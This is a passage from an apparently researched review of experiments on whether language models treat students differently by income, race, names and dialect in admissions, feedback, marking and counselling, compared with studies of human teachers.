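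The models favoured applicants with signs of hardship, even when academic records were similar. Among applicants with the strongest records, for example, Gemma admitted 27 percent of the poorest fifth when given the acceptance rate of a highly selective college. That was more than four times its rate for the richest fifth.

Nghiem and colleagues estimated the effect of each clue separately as an *odds ratio*, the factor by which it multiplies the odds of admission. Take an applicant with a 20 percent chance, or odds of 1 to 4. An odds ratio of 2.25 raises the chance to 36 percent, and one of 10.3 raises it to 72 percent. These are the ratios for the quick answers, followed by those for the reasoned answers:

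| Model | Qualifies for a fee waiver | First in the family at college | Academic record one fifth higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | 2.25 → 3.67 | 1.89 → 1.38 | 2.73 → 2.74 |
| Mistral | 2.04 → 1.70 | 5.75 → 3.54 | 2.94 → 1.58 |
| Qwen | 1.86 → 2.10 | 10.30 → 7.22 | 2.45 → 2.08 |
| Llama | – → 2.10 | – → 3.38 | – → 1.69 |

Llama has no quick figures because it rejected nearly everyone until it had to explain itself.

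The models favoured applicants whose profiles stated hardship plainly, but they also gave a slight edge to applicants from richer neighbourhoods and private schools. In the quick answers, moving an applicant's ZIP code up one income quintile multiplied the odds of admission by 1.03 to 1.08, and attending a public school slightly lowered them.

### Quick and reasoned answers

Nghiem and colleagues write in their abstract that reasoning amplified the models' preference for poor applicants, but in their results that it generally weakened the effects. Their table supports neither claim as a general rule. In all three models with results both with and without reasoning, being first in the family to attend college counted for less when the model reasoned, but the fee waiver counted for more in two of them.

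Part of the disagreement disappears when hardship is compared with academic performance, which also lost influence in Mistral and Qwen. Odds ratios multiply, so we compare them by dividing their logarithms. In Mistral's quick answers, a fee waiver had about 0.66 times the effect of a one-fifth rise in academic record (ln 2.04 ÷ ln 2.94). In its reasoned answers, it had about 1.16 times the effect (ln 1.70 ÷ ln 1.58). The same ratio rose from 0.81 to 1.29 in Gemma and from 0.69 to 1.01 in Qwen. By this measure, a fee waiver gained weight in all three models when they explained their answers, even where its odds ratio fell. Being first in the family gained weight in Mistral, barely changed in Qwen and lost weight in Gemma.

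The explanations give some idea of how the models used these facts. Nghiem and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini label 60,000 of them. About two thirds mentioned whether the applicant was first in the family to attend college, while only 5 percent mentioned the ZIP code. Roughly a third cited hardship as making up for weak grades or activities.

The models also often treated a lack of hardship as a weakness. When applicants were not the first in their family to attend college, about 46 percent of the explanations counted that against them. This departs from the College Board's guidance on holistic review, which asks colleges to consider each applicant's achievements in context and does not treat an ordinary background as a fault. Nghiem and colleagues warn against calling the models either fair-minded or prejudiced against the rich, and they note that a written explanation may not reflect how a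 model reached its decision.

### Why the direction changes

A model can consistently favour poor applicants and still give poor students simpler lessons, because income plays a different role in each task. A tutor who hasn't seen any of a student's work has to guess how well prepared the student is, and may base that guess on income. An admissions officer already has the student's grades and may use income to interpret them.

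The same set of beliefs can lead to both results. Suppose a test score is the sum of a student's capacity and the help the student has had, such as good schools and private tutoring. Capacity averages 50 points among both rich and poor students, but help adds 20 points for the rich and 5 for the poor. Without a score, the best guess is 70 for a rich student and 55 for a poor one, so the poor student gets the easier lesson. Now suppose both score 65. Subtracting the help leaves 45 for the rich student and 60 for the poor one, so the poor student looks like the better prospect.

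The instructions in the two studies pushed the models toward these results. In the teaching study, the model had to estimate what the student could handle, whereas Nghiem and colleagues told the models to use only the information in the profile and not to "infer or assume any missing details".

But the models may have based their admissions decisions on fairness rather than on estimates of capacity. A college place is a benefit, and a model may give one to a poor applicant without rating the applicant's ability highly. The explanations that treated hardship as compensation for weak results are at least as consistent with fairness as with an estimate of capacity. If fairness was the basis, the admissions results are weak evidence of what the models expect poor students to achieve.

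In college advice, unlike admissions, the model suggests where a student should apply. *Where Should I Study?* (2025) tested which universities models recommend to students described as high-class or low-class. For low-class students, the reputation score of Mistral's recommendations fell by 41 percent, and the other models also favoured less prestigious universities. Some of this could be sensible advice about cost, though the study notes that many prestigious universities offer scholarships. Students who don't apply to a prestigious university because of this advice can't benefit from lenient admissions there.

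The teaching and admissions results also come from different models. Nghiem and colleagues tested admissions on models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, far smaller than the main models in the teaching audit. A direct test would give the same model the same students in both tasks, with and without their grades. If the explanation based on preparation is correct, adding grades should shrink the gap in teaching, and removing them should weaken or reverse the preference for poor applicants in admissions.

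## Do models expect less of Black and Hispanic students?

Evidence of bias by race is weaker and more mixed than evidence of bias by income, including in the audits by Weissburg and colleagues and by Gupta and colleagues. When a model has to guess which student solved a mathematics problem, it tends to attribute the wrong answer to the Black student. When it marks a mathematics solution, the student's race makes no consistent difference. Its feedback on essays changes with race, but in different ways for Black and Hispanic students.

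The results also depend on how the prompt indicates the student's race. A sentence such as "The student is Black" states only race, although the model may still associate being Black with poverty. A name or a way of writing can also suggest social class, country of birth or skill in English, which makes it harder to tell which trait affected the model's response.

### Feedback on identical essays

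The clearest test of how models respond to a student's stated race is the essay experiment by Tan and colleagues. It used 600 essays, half of them letters to a school principal about compulsory community service and half arguing that a face-like shape on Mars is a natural landform. GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 Turbo and two Llama models, all from 2024 or earlier, commented on each essay as a middle school English teacher.

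Tan and colleagues then compared the words in the comments. For each word, they calculated how much likelier it was to appear when the prompt called the student Black than when it called the same essay's writer White. They kept words with a reliable difference in more than one model and listed the strongest 20 or so in each direction. They did the same for Hispanic students. These are some of the words:

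| Label, compared with "White" | More common in the feedback | Less common in the feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Black | great, excellent, powerful, experience, perspective, systemic | should, grammar, spelling, unclear, evidence, claim |
| Hispanic | English, vocabulary, verb, formal, family, cultural | evidence, claim, argument, reasoning, counterargument, error |

The Hispanic list is easy to interpret because the team made a similar list for students officially designated as English language learners. Seven of the words that became more common for Hispanic students are also on that list, including "English", "verb" and "vocabulary". Twelve words became rarer for both groups, and most of them concern the argument. The models treated "Hispanic" much like a statement that the student was still learning English. This stereotype concerns command of the language rather than capacity to learn.

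Tan and colleagues write that the feedback also assumed Black students had limited English, but their word lists don't support this. The words that mark feedback for Black students don't overlap with those that mark feedback for English learners, and "grammar", "spelling" and "correct" became rarer in feedback for Black students.

Another list compares feedback for students who, according to the prompt, did not meet academic standards with feedback for students who exceeded them. Eleven of the 20 words that were rarer for Black students than for White students are typical of feedback for the low achievers, such as "should", "check" and "unclear". So the label "Black" made the feedback less like what these models give weak students.

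That could mean the models rated the essays more highly, or that they held back criticism, as human evaluators sometimes do with minority students for fear of appearing racist. Word counts can't distinguish between these explanations, but either way a Black student would get fewer comments on evidence and claims.

The shift is modest. Without any label, words from the Black list made up 1.0 percent of the feedback, excluding common words and words about the essay topic. With the label "Black" they made up 2.9 percent, and with the label "White" 1.4 percent. For the Hispanic list, the figures were 1.7, 3.7 and 2.0 percent. Tan and colleagues chose the words because they were common in this feedback and then counted them in the same feedback, so some of this increase was inevitable. Counting them in comments on a new set of essays would give a fairer estimate.

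The word lists for race and gender also varied with the writing task. Only 24 to 38 percent of the top words matched between the two tasks, compared with 63 to 72 percent for labels such as low achievement. Many of the words that didn't match were near-synonyms, so the themes varied less than the words did.

### Ready-made explanations

Mekky and colleagues repeated the ranking task with newer models and 928 topics, each with explanations at five levels. Their results can't show how models treat Black or Hispanic students, because the six profiles combine "male" or "female" with "Western", "Arab" or "Asian". When there is a gap between groups, the scores also don't show which group got the easier texts.

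The scores may not reflect the size of a gap either, for the same reason as the normalised scores in the original audit. If so, they show only whether region or gender accounted for more of the difference, and the larger factor changed with the model's role. GPT-4.1-mini scored 0.84 for region and 0.07 for gender when it played the teacher, but 0.50 for region and 0.83 for gender when it played the student.

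### Guessing who got the answer right

Zhou and Di Eugenio (2025) tested whether models associate correct answers with particular groups in *Veracity Bias and Beyond*. They gave five models problems, each with one correct and one incorrect answer, and asked which answer came from a White, a Black or an Asian student. In one problem, Washington has 140 goats and Paddington has 40 more, and the two answers for the total are 320 (correct) and 180 (incorrect). The answers contain no clues about who wrote them, so an unbiased model would assign them at random or refuse.

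The team used 100 problems in each subject and included only problems that the model could reliably solve. For each group, they subtracted its share of the correct answers from its share of the incorrect ones. A model that gave Black students 45 percent of the incorrect answers and 17 percent of the correct ones would score 28 points for that group. The table gives the group with the highest score, which is the one that the model most associated with being wrong:

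| Model | Mathematics | Coding | Common sense |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Black, 21 | White, 46 | Asian, 23 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Black, 36 | Black, 10 | Black, 10 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | Black, 20 | Black, 28 | Black, 25 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Black, 28 | Black, 42 | Black, 16 |
| Llama 3 8B | Black, 38 | White, 16 | Black, 10 |

All five models associated wrong answers in mathematics with Black students more than with any other group. With 100 problems, random assignment would give a highest score of about 7 or 8 points. Chance therefore can't explain the mathematics results, though it might explain some of the scores of 10.

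In coding, the pattern holds for only three of the five models, although Zhou and Di Eugenio write in their abstract that it is consistent there too. GPT-4o tended to attribute correct programs to Asian students and faulty ones to White students, and it attributed few of either to Black students. This may reflect a stereotype about who writes programs at all, which comparing correct and incorrect answers doesn't capture.

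These scores also don't measure how strongly a model associates a group with failure. Zhou and Di Eugenio set the temperature to zero, so each model gave its most probable answer. Suppose a model assigns a 34 percent chance that a wrong answer came from the Black student and 33 percent for each of the others. It will pick the Black student every time, just as it would at 90 percent. The team shuffled the options, which reduces this effect but doesn't remove it.

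Most of the models answered without objection. GPT-4o refused 14 percent of the mathematics requests and 28 percent of the coding requests. No model refused when names typical of each group replaced the racial labels, and the patterns were similar. Asking for a written explanation generally reduced the gaps. In one case, Gemini assigned the two answers to a Black and an Asian student, then added that assigning answers by race was inappropriate.

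### Marking the same solution

Zhou and Di Eugenio's second experiment, which added Hispanic students, was closer to how a school might use a model. They gave models the same solution several times, each time with a different student, such as "Camila, Ethnicity: Hispanic", and asked for a mark.

In mathematics, none of the four models reported showed a statistically significant gap between racial groups. GPT-4o's largest gap favoured Black students. On 8 percent of the problems, it marked a solution correct for a Black student and incorrect for a White one. But GPT-4o's marking was erratic in general. It changed its mark on 17 percent of the solutions when the race changed, and on 9 percent when only a meaningless placeholder changed.

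Across all the mathematics solutions, marking errors did not fall consistently on Black students, so a single example can be misleading here. In one case that Zhou and Di Eugenio print, a model marked the answer r = 14 as correct for Emily and incorrect for Ebony, then explained to Ebony that the correct answer was r = 14.

The contrast with the guessing experiment makes sense, because race was the only information the model had there, while a model that can check an answer can tell whether it is correct without using the student's race.

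Essays leave more to the marker's judgment, and the team did find significant gaps in their scores. In three models, the largest gap favoured Hispanic writers over Asian ones. GPT-4o gave the Hispanic writer the higher score on 13.3 percent of the essays. In Gemini, the largest gap favoured White writers over Asian ones. None of these gaps disadvantaged Black or Hispanic students.

All the essay percentages are multiples of one thirtieth, which suggests a sample of only 30 essays. If so, 13.3 percent is four essays. Even if no essay changed in the opposite direction, an exact test on four changes would give a p-value of 0.125, above the usual threshold of 0.05.

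### Talent, effort or luck

A model can discount a successful student's ability by attributing the success to luck. *Talent or Luck?* (Raj, Banerjee and colleagues, 2025) tested for this in three open models: Aya Expanse 8B, Qwen 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. The prompts gave a person's name and their race, religion or nationality, then described a success, such as winning a national mathematics competition, or a failure. The model then chose effort, ability, task difficulty or luck as the cause.

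Psychologists call effort and ability internal causes, and difficulty and luck external ones. Raj and colleagues calculated a score from the probabilities that the model gave to each option:

d = (effort + ability) − (difficulty + luck)

This d, unlike Cohen's d, runs from −1, when the model credits only circumstances, to +1, when it credits only the person.

Raj and colleagues conclude that marginalised groups get less credit for success and more blame for failure, but their detailed results for race are less consistent. When the prompt mentioned a second person with the same outcome, Aya and Llama shifted toward internal causes for Black, White and Hispanic people alike, whether they had succeeded or failed. Qwen was least likely to credit East Asians for their success. In stories about art and leisure, Black people did worse than any other group, but the models were also more likely to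 blame White people for their own failures, the reverse of the expected pattern.

For race, between 80 and 87 percent of the tests in each model remained significant after FDR correction. But these tests compare each group's score with zero, so they show only that a model preferred one kind of cause to the other, not that it treated racial groups differently. A model that gave every racial group a d of 0.4 could get a significant result on every test.

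Adding effort and ability together can also hide how a model judges ability. Suppose a model explains one student's success with probabilities of 0.20 for effort and 0.50 for ability, and another's with 0.50 for effort and 0.20 for ability. The remaining 0.30 goes to difficulty and luck, so d is 0.4 for both students, even though the model attributes the first student's success more to ability and the second's more to effort. Raj and colleagues acknowledge that separating the two could reveal stereotypes that the combined score hides. Until someone does so, the experiment reveals little about whether models consider Black or Hispanic students less able.

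### What a name gives away

Teachers and students rarely tell a chatbot a student's race, but names appear on essays, class lists and accounts. In *Name of Thrones*, Sakunkoo and Sakunkoo (2025) asked GPT-4o-mini to predict students' scores from their names alone. They made 25,000 Chinese, Indian, Thai, Hispanic and White full names, and another 20,000 that paired White first names with the other groups' surnames.

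One prompt asked for school mathematics scores. Another asked for scores out of 150 on the AMC 10, an American competition for students in tenth grade and below. The table gives the average predictions for boys, first from the main experiment and then from the one that added the mixed names:

| Names | School mathematics, main | School mathematics, with mixed names | AMC 10, main | AMC 10, with mixed names |
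|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 87.8 | 86.1 | 135 | 131.3 |
| Indian | 85.6 | 83.2 | 128 | 127.1 |
| White | 84.7 | 81.2 | 133 | 122.8 |
| Hispanic | 82.2 | 80.8 | 122 | 122.2 |
| Thai | 79.2 | 80.8 | 113 | 121.8 |

In the main experiment, the model predicted scores for boys with Hispanic names that were 2.5 points lower than for boys with White names in school mathematics and 11 points lower in the competition. These gaps reflect stereotypes, as does the high ranking of the Chinese names. The results for Thai names don't fit the usual stereotype of Asian students. They ranked below the Hispanic names and, in the competition, 22 points below the Chinese names. An audit with a single "Asian" category would miss this difference. The model also predicted higher school mathematics scores for girls than for boys in all five groups.

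The second experiment makes the Hispanic result much less certain. When the mixed names were included, the gap between White and Hispanic boys shrank from 2.5 points to 0.4 in school mathematics, and from 11 points to 0.6 in the competition. The model scored several students in a single prompt, so it may have rated each name against the others on the list, which could explain the change. GPT-4o-mini's estimates for boys with Hispanic names don't seem to be fixed.

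A White first name didn't help such a boy either. His predicted school score was 80.9 with one and 80.8 without. A White first name did raise the predicted score for Thai and Chinese girls.

Llama 3.2 refused most of the requests but did predict competition scores: 95 points for White and Indian names, 91 for Chinese, 89 for Hispanic and 84 for Thai. Hispanic names again scored below White ones, but Chinese names no longer ranked first, so even the favourable stereotype depends on the model.

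It is unclear what the models were responding to. Siwakorn Khandhawit, one of the paper's example names, could belong to an American teenager, but it could also suggest a recent immigrant or someone in Thailand who has never heard of the AMC 10. Names also carry information about class. Sakunkoo and Sakunkoo took some of the names from lists of delegates to academic and music competitions, who tend to come from wealthier families. They expect this to affect all the groups about equally, but the native speakers who reviewed the names checked them for origin and gender, not class.

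The experiment includes no Black names, because many Black Americans have the same surnames as White Americans. To make a name recognisably Black, researchers usually have to use a distinctive first name, such as Lakisha, and such names are more common in poorer families. A low prediction for Lakisha could therefore be a response to her race, her family's income or both.

Sakunkoo and Sakunkoo recount an example from the economist David Figlio, in which a boy named Damarcus scored 1.1 percentile points lower than his brother Dwayne and 0.75 points higher than his brother Da'Quan. Figlio's explanation was that teachers expect less of children whose names suggest low status. Brothers have the same parents and usually the same race, so the family's race can't account for the difference. An audit could separate the effects of race and status by choosing Black and White names from families with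 similar incomes, or by stating the family's income next to every name.

In the essay experiment, Tan and colleagues found that names had weaker and less consistent effects than labels. Names typical of Black students led the models to use more of the words typical of feedback for students labeled Black. Names that were not White or not male also slightly increased the use of words typical of feedback for students with a learning disability or low motivation, which would suggest lower expectations.

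### Dialect, second-language English and style

Even without a name, a model may be able to guess a student's background from the wording of a message. *Implicit Personalization in Language Models* (Jin, Heil and colleagues, 2024) gave an early general account of this. In its example, a user asks what color a football is. The American spelling "color" suggests a user whose football is brown, while "colour" suggests one whose football is black and white.

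To detect the effect, Jin and colleagues rewrite a question in the style of another group, keep its meaning the same, and test whether the model's answers differ. They discuss education as a case where such tailoring is harmful, but the students in their example differ in socioeconomic background, not race. If the rewritten question is also vaguer or contains a misconception, the model may be responding to what the student seems to know rather than to the group's style.

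Jadhav, Danve and Shaw (2026), in *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models*, used a similar design to study marking. They wrote answers to 60 questions, 20 each in mathematics, programming and essay writing. They rewrote each answer once with grammar errors, once in informal language, and once in phrasing typical of people who learned English as a second language. One informal solution ends "just divide by 2 and boom x = 4". They had Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B score every version on a scale from 1 to 10, and instructed the models to ignore grammar, style and non-standard English.

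The instructions did not work for essays, where the rewritten versions lost this many points on average:

| Version of the essay | Llama 3.3 70B | Qwen 2.5 72B |
|---|---|---|
| Informal language | 1.90 | 1.20 |
| Second-language phrasing | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| Grammar errors | 0.60 | 0.30 |

Of the 12 comparisons in mathematics and programming, the only significant one was Qwen's 0.40-point deduction for second-language phrasing in mathematics. As with stated race, the models were fairer where they could check the answer. This may not hold for weaker work, because both models gave nearly perfect marks to most of the mathematics answers, and a half-correct solution would have left them more room for judgment.

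It is harder to tell how much of the essay penalty is unfair, because style and content are difficult to separate. Slang, for example, can make a claim less precise. Jadhav and colleagues both wrote the essays and judged their content, without independent markers. A human marker given the same instructions might also have taken off some points, and comparing human scores with the models' would show how much of the penalty is specific to the models.

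The link to race is also indirect. A penalty for second-language phrasing would affect students who had recently arrived from Poland as well as Mexico, but not Hispanic students who grew up speaking English. The experiment is even less informative about Black students, because African American English is a dialect with consistent grammatical rules, and neither slang nor scattered errors can stand in for it.

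Tan and colleagues used real essays and knew the demographic characteristics of the students who wrote them, so they could check whether the feedback varied with the actual writer. It varied only slightly. Labels in the prompt, including the student's race, often affected the four models' feedback about ten times as much as the writers' real characteristics or the essays' quality did.

### How teachers judged identical solutions

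Human teachers also treat marking a student's work differently from judging the student's ability. In *Teachers' Bias Against the Mathematical Ability of Female, Black, and Hispanic Students* (2020), Copur-Gencturk, Cimpian and colleagues asked 390 teachers to evaluate 18 solutions to mathematics problems. They randomly assigned each solution a name that suggested the student's gender and race.

The names did not detectably affect whether teachers considered a solution correct. But teachers rated the mathematical ability of Black, Hispanic and female students lower for the same work, and the bias was largest against Black and Hispanic girls. Teachers who were not White favoured White students over students of colour, while White teachers, most of whom were women, favoured boys over girls.

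The experiment by Zhou and Di Eugenio tests only how models mark students' work, not how they judge students' ability. A model could give Emily's and Ebony's solutions the same mark and still recommend the harder course only to Emily. To find out, researchers would have to give it the same solution under both names and ask for an estimate of ability as well as a mark.

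## Does the gap close when the model sees the student's record?

In school counselling, the gap between models' ratings of rich and poor students mostly closed once the models had grades and attendance figures. But in the essay experiment by Tan and colleagues, a label still changed the feedback even though the prompt contained the whole essay. Whether the gap closes seems to depend largely on how much the record leaves open to interpretation.

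### One student at nine levels of detail

The counselling experiment by Adamczyk and colleagues is the largest test of how a student's record affects a model's estimate. It covers six models: OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and GPT-5-nano, DeepSeek Chat and DeepSeek Reasoner, xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast and Google's Gemini Flash 3.5. The team wrote cases for ten decisions, such as college advice, course placement, selection for gifted programmes, repeated absences and discipline. The models answered three questions about each case, and each answer counted as a score from 1 to 4.

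Every case appeared 15 times, each time with a different description of the student. The control description was "a student". Eight descriptions combined a gender with a race (African American, Hispanic, Asian or White), four gave a social class (low-income, working-class, middle-class or affluent), and two referred to immigration ("first-generation" and "immigrant family").

The team also varied how much other information they gave the model. In the table, GPA is the American grade point average, usually on a scale from 0 to 4.

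| Level | What the model learns besides the label |
|---|---|
| Label only | The student is up for college recommendations |
| Context | Third year at the school; a typical student who does the work |
| Vague praise | Hardworking, takes part in class, motivated |
| Vague criticism | Inconsistent, sometimes disengaged, misses some assignments |
| Average record | GPA 2.8, attendance 88%, one activity; teachers say average |
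| Strong record | GPA 3.8, attendance 96%, two clubs; teachers say excellent |
| Weak record | GPA 1.9, attendance 72%, two disciplinary incidents; teachers say struggling |
| Strong record, critical teachers | GPA 3.6, attendance 94%, but unmotivated |
| Weak record, admiring teachers | GPA 2.1, attendance 76%, but brilliant and facing outside difficulties |

With ten versions of each case at each level, this makes 40,500 answers per model and 243,000 in all.

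### How far the gap shrank

In the college case, when the model knew only the label, low-income students scored 0.42 points below the control and affluent students 0.47 above it. The gap was even wider in graduation planning, where the questions concern the student's future career, potential and chance of success. There, low-income students scored 0.59 points below the control and affluent students 0.39 above it, a gap of almost one point on a scale with three points between top and bottom.

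A little context doesn't necessarily narrow the gap. In the college case, the advantage of Asian girls over the control grew from 0.36 to 0.46 when the prompt included a sentence describing the student as typical and doing the work, a description that fits almost anyone.

Giving the models numbers narrowed the gap much more. For the social class labels, the average distance from the control fell from 0.31 with the label alone to 0.08 with an average record. For the racial labels, it fell from 0.15 to 0.06. Across all groups, Adamczyk and colleagues report an average distance of 0.19 for vague descriptions and 0.07 for concrete ones. These results fit the idea that the models had used the label to fill in missing information.

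Some of the remaining 0.07 may be due to chance. Random variation keeps an average of absolute distances above zero even when the groups don't really differ, as with the tutoring gaps that Zhao and colleagues averaged. Each comparison within a decision uses 180 answers per group (ten versions, three questions, six models). If a quarter of those answers moved up or down a point at random, chance alone would produce an average distance of about 0.03.

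DeepSeek Reasoner may account for much of the remaining effect. With an average record, it rated students with a label 0.29 points above the control on average, while the other models' average differences were close to zero. Averaged over six models, 0.29 adds about 0.05 to the pooled figure. So for most of these models, an average record may have removed nearly all of the effect this test can detect.

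The overall count of significant results covers only six of the ten decisions. In the other four (academic support, absences, behaviour and discipline), the answers to the three questions weren't consistent enough with one another to average, so the team analysed those questions separately. The six decisions, nine levels and 14 labels make 756 comparisons with the control, and 111 of them (14.7 percent) were significant after FDR correction. Most of the other 645 gaps were probably small, and some may have been real but too small for 180 answers to confirm.

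Race and immigration had less consistent effects than class. The model rated Hispanic boys 0.28 points below the control for gifted programmes. When it had only the label, it rated students from immigrant families 0.34 points below the control for the same programmes, although immigration labels slightly raised scores overall.

### Criticism and blame

Oddly, nearly every label raised the rating when the case contained vague criticism, describing the student as inconsistent and sometimes disengaged. For gifted programmes, African American boys scored 0.56 above the control and Asian girls 0.52 above. In graduation planning, Asian girls scored 0.62 above the control and African American girls 0.50 above.

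Adamczyk and colleagues suggest that models favour some groups because their training overcorrected for prejudice. That can't be the whole explanation here, because all the racial groups gained, including White students. Perhaps any detail about a student leads a model to give criticism less weight, or perhaps a model accepts criticism more readily when the person is described only as "a student".

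The result also shows a weakness in comparing every group only with the control. In the gifted case, African American boys and Asian girls were both more than half a point from the control but only 0.04 from each other, so a school that labels every student would see almost no difference between them. Similarly, DeepSeek Reasoner's bonus of 0.29 for labelled students shows that the label still mattered when the model had a student's record, but not that the model favoured the rich over the poor.

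The gap in blame reversed when the models saw an average record. The models rated whether a student's difficulties came from a lack of effort or from outside circumstances, with higher scores for circumstances. After vague praise, students from immigrant families scored 0.25 below the control and working-class students 0.23 below, which means the models blamed them more. With an average record, the same groups scored 0.30 and 0.29 above the control.

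In this case the record didn't shrink the label's effect. The effect changed direction, swinging by more than half a point, and ended slightly further from the control than it began. A plausible reason is that the model treats a hard background as an explanation for a GPA of 2.8 and some missed school. A sympathetic teacher might reason the same way, but that reasoning isn't obviously fair to a middle-class student with the same attendance whose sick parent the case doesn't mention.

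### Differences between the models

GPT-5.2 was the closest to neutral. On average, only one of the 14 labels, "working-class", made a significant difference to its ratings. Grok 4.1 Fast gave the largest penalties of any model to low-income and working-class students, and the largest bonus to affluent ones. Gemini Flash didn't rate any group below the control on average. After vague criticism, it rated labelled students 0.52 points higher, the largest increase of any model.

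Positive and negative shifts cancel in these averages, so a small average can hide larger gaps. A model that marked poor students down by half a point when given only the label, and up by half a point after vague criticism, would average zero. DeepSeek Chat's average for low-income students was only 0.03 below the control, but it could hide shifts like these. The same can happen when averaging over groups, because a bonus for the affluent can offset a penalty for the poor. GPT-5.2's average was low both by group and by level of detail, which makes hidden gaps less likely without ruling them out.

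DeepSeek Reasoner works through a question before answering, yet it responded to the grades less than DeepSeek Chat did. If reasoning made models rely on the evidence, we would expect the opposite, but one pair of models is too little to generalise from.

### What a one-letter answer can hide

Single-letter answers are easy to score, but they can hide or exaggerate a gap. Suppose a model's estimate of potential is 2.3 for an affluent student and 1.8 for a poor one. If it picks the nearest option, both get a 2 and the half-point gap disappears. If the estimates are instead 2.6 and 2.4, the students get a 3 and a 2, and a gap of 0.2 becomes a full point.

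Averaging over many cases reduces this problem, but it doesn't help when the record nearly determines the answer. The average record includes a statement that teachers describe the student as average, and the options for potential run from below average to exceptional, so a model can match the wording without weighing the grades. Likewise, a model that sees a GPA of 3.8 and the word "excellent" may choose a high option for every student, in which case the ratings can't show a gap.

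The obvious check would be to give the model the grades without the teachers' verdict and record the probability it assigns to each letter. That would also show which part of the record matters, because the model now receives grades, attendance, discipline, activities and the teachers' opinion together.

The team ran each question once, except in a stability test where DeepSeek Chat answered all the label-only questions five times. Its scores correlated at 0.89 between runs, which suggests they are fairly stable. The other five models may be more or less stable than DeepSeek Chat.

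The cases are also more complete and consistent than real school records, in which a transfer student may have no grades for a year, or good marks in mathematics and terrible ones in English. The experiment tested counselling decisions, so it can't show whether a model tutor that knows students' grades would stop writing simpler explanations for poor students. The cases are American, so the experiment didn't test caste either.

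### Hannah's test

An experiment on people found nearly the reverse of the counselling result. In *A Hypothesis-Confirming Bias in Labeling Effects*, Darley and Gross (1983) had 70 Princeton students evaluate Hannah, a nine-year-old white girl in fourth grade.

Some participants saw a film of Hannah in a poor city neighbourhood and read that her father was a meat packer and her mother a seamstress. Others saw her in a suburb of large houses and read that her father was an attorney and her mother a freelance writer. Half of each group then rated her ability straight away. The other half first watched a 12-minute tape of her answering 25 test problems. She got some easy ones wrong and some hard ones right, and seemed attentive at some moments and distracted at others.

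Here are the average ratings in mathematics, as school grades:

| | Believed she was well-off | Believed she was poor | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Background only | 4.03 | 3.85 | 0.18 |
| Background and test | 4.10 | 3.04 | 1.06 |

People who knew only Hannah's background placed her close to her actual grade, whatever her social class. Among people who watched the same tape, ratings for the two social classes differed by about a year of school. Ratings for reading and for a set of school subjects that included science and social studies followed the same pattern, though a small gap had already appeared in that set before the test.

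Another ten people watched the test without learning anything about Hannah's family, and rated her mathematics at 3.5. Her performance was apparently rather weak, and people who thought she was poor lowered their estimate well below this baseline, while people who thought she was well-off hardly changed theirs.

Darley and Gross explain this as biased hypothesis testing. Most people know that social class is a poor basis for judging one child, so they avoid judging on class alone. But they still form a hypothesis from it, and when they see evidence, they notice the parts that fit. Participants who believed Hannah was well-off rated the test as harder, at a level of 4.8, compared with 3.9 in the other group. They estimated that she had answered 94 percent of the easy problems correctly, while the other group estimated 79 percent. They cited the test, not her background, as the reason for their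 ratings.

### Why models and people might differ

Part of the contrast may arise because people had ways to avoid guessing that the models lacked. For 20 ratings of traits such as motivation and logical reasoning, Darley and Gross let people tick a box marked "insufficient information". Those who hadn't seen the test ticked it 43 percent of the time, compared with 22 percent for those who had. The ability ratings had no such box, but people knew Hannah's grade and could give that as their answer. The models had to pick a letter, and when they saw only a label, they had no figure to base their choice on.

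Participants may also have hidden what they thought. Darley and Gross made the answers anonymous to reduce this problem, but acknowledge that participants might still have avoided answers that looked prejudiced. If so, class affected their private estimates from the start, and the test only gave them an acceptable reason to express those estimates.

The evidence also differed, because Hannah's tape was deliberately inconsistent, while a GPA of 2.8 is already a summary and leaves little to misremember or reinterpret. Darley and Gross suspected that clear evidence against a stereotype would weaken the stereotype's effect. The counselling cases in which the grades and the teachers disagree are more like Hannah's tape, but they state the conflict explicitly in a sentence or two.

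Perhaps people don't differ from the models, though. The magazine Quillette (2015) reports that two attempts to repeat the experiment exactly failed and found the opposite pattern, with people applying the stereotype when they had no other information about the person, as most of the counselling models did. This account is secondhand, but Jussim (2015), in *Précis of Social Perception and Social Reality*, also argues that the classic studies of expectations have a poor record of replication and that the average effects are small or moderate at best. The original experiment had only 15 people in each of its four main groups, so its dramatic result deserves less confidence than its fame suggests.

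A stereotype may still have some effect even if a student's record usually outweighs it. Bettencourt et al. (2015), in a meta-analysis (a statistical summary of many studies), write that qualifications may matter more than race when people judge competence, but that people may still judge equally qualified candidates differently by race. A test of a model therefore has to hold the grades fixed and change the label, as the counselling experiment did, and not just show that grades affect the model's answer more than the label does.

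### When the model sees the work itself

Nobody seems to have given a language model a transcript of Hannah's 25 answers with each family background and asked for her grade level. The closest experiments are on marking and feedback, where the model sees the same piece of work with different descriptions of its author.

A student's label has little room to affect the score when the work has a checkable answer. Zhou and Di Eugenio found no significant racial gaps when models marked mathematics solutions. Writing, like Hannah's tape, leaves more room for interpretation. Delikoura and colleagues describe an experiment in which Warr had ChatGPT 3.5 score identical samples of student writing with different descriptions of the writer. The scores shifted subtly with cues about race, income and schooling. They also depended on the order of the prompts within a conversation, as if the model were grading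 each student against the previous ones. A teacher who pastes in a class's essays one after another could run into the same effect.

The essay feedback that Tan and colleagues collected shows that labels can change a model's response when no score is involved. Students labelled Asian or female also received more praise and less constructive criticism, and the models often wrote "we" and "our", which suggests solidarity with the student. The models didn't have to misread the essay to do this. They could recognise the same weak paragraph in every case and mention it only to some students.

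A record helps more in counselling than in feedback, perhaps because grades largely determine the answer to a counsellor's question about a student's potential. Commenting on an essay also requires deciding what the student needs to hear, which the essay alone doesn't determine.

In the admissions experiment by Nghiem and colleagues, the models favoured applicants with signs of hardship even when they saw a fairly complete academic record. When they had to explain their decisions, three of the four models also overturned their own rejections more often for poorer applicants. The experiment compared applicants within the same fifth of academic performance, so their records weren't matched exactly. But the loose matching can't explain the preference, because test scores rise with income in the fictional data, so the poorer applicants in each fifth probably had slightly weaker scores. Here the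 applicants' background affected how the models used the record, much as it did when the counselling models explained a student's difficulties.

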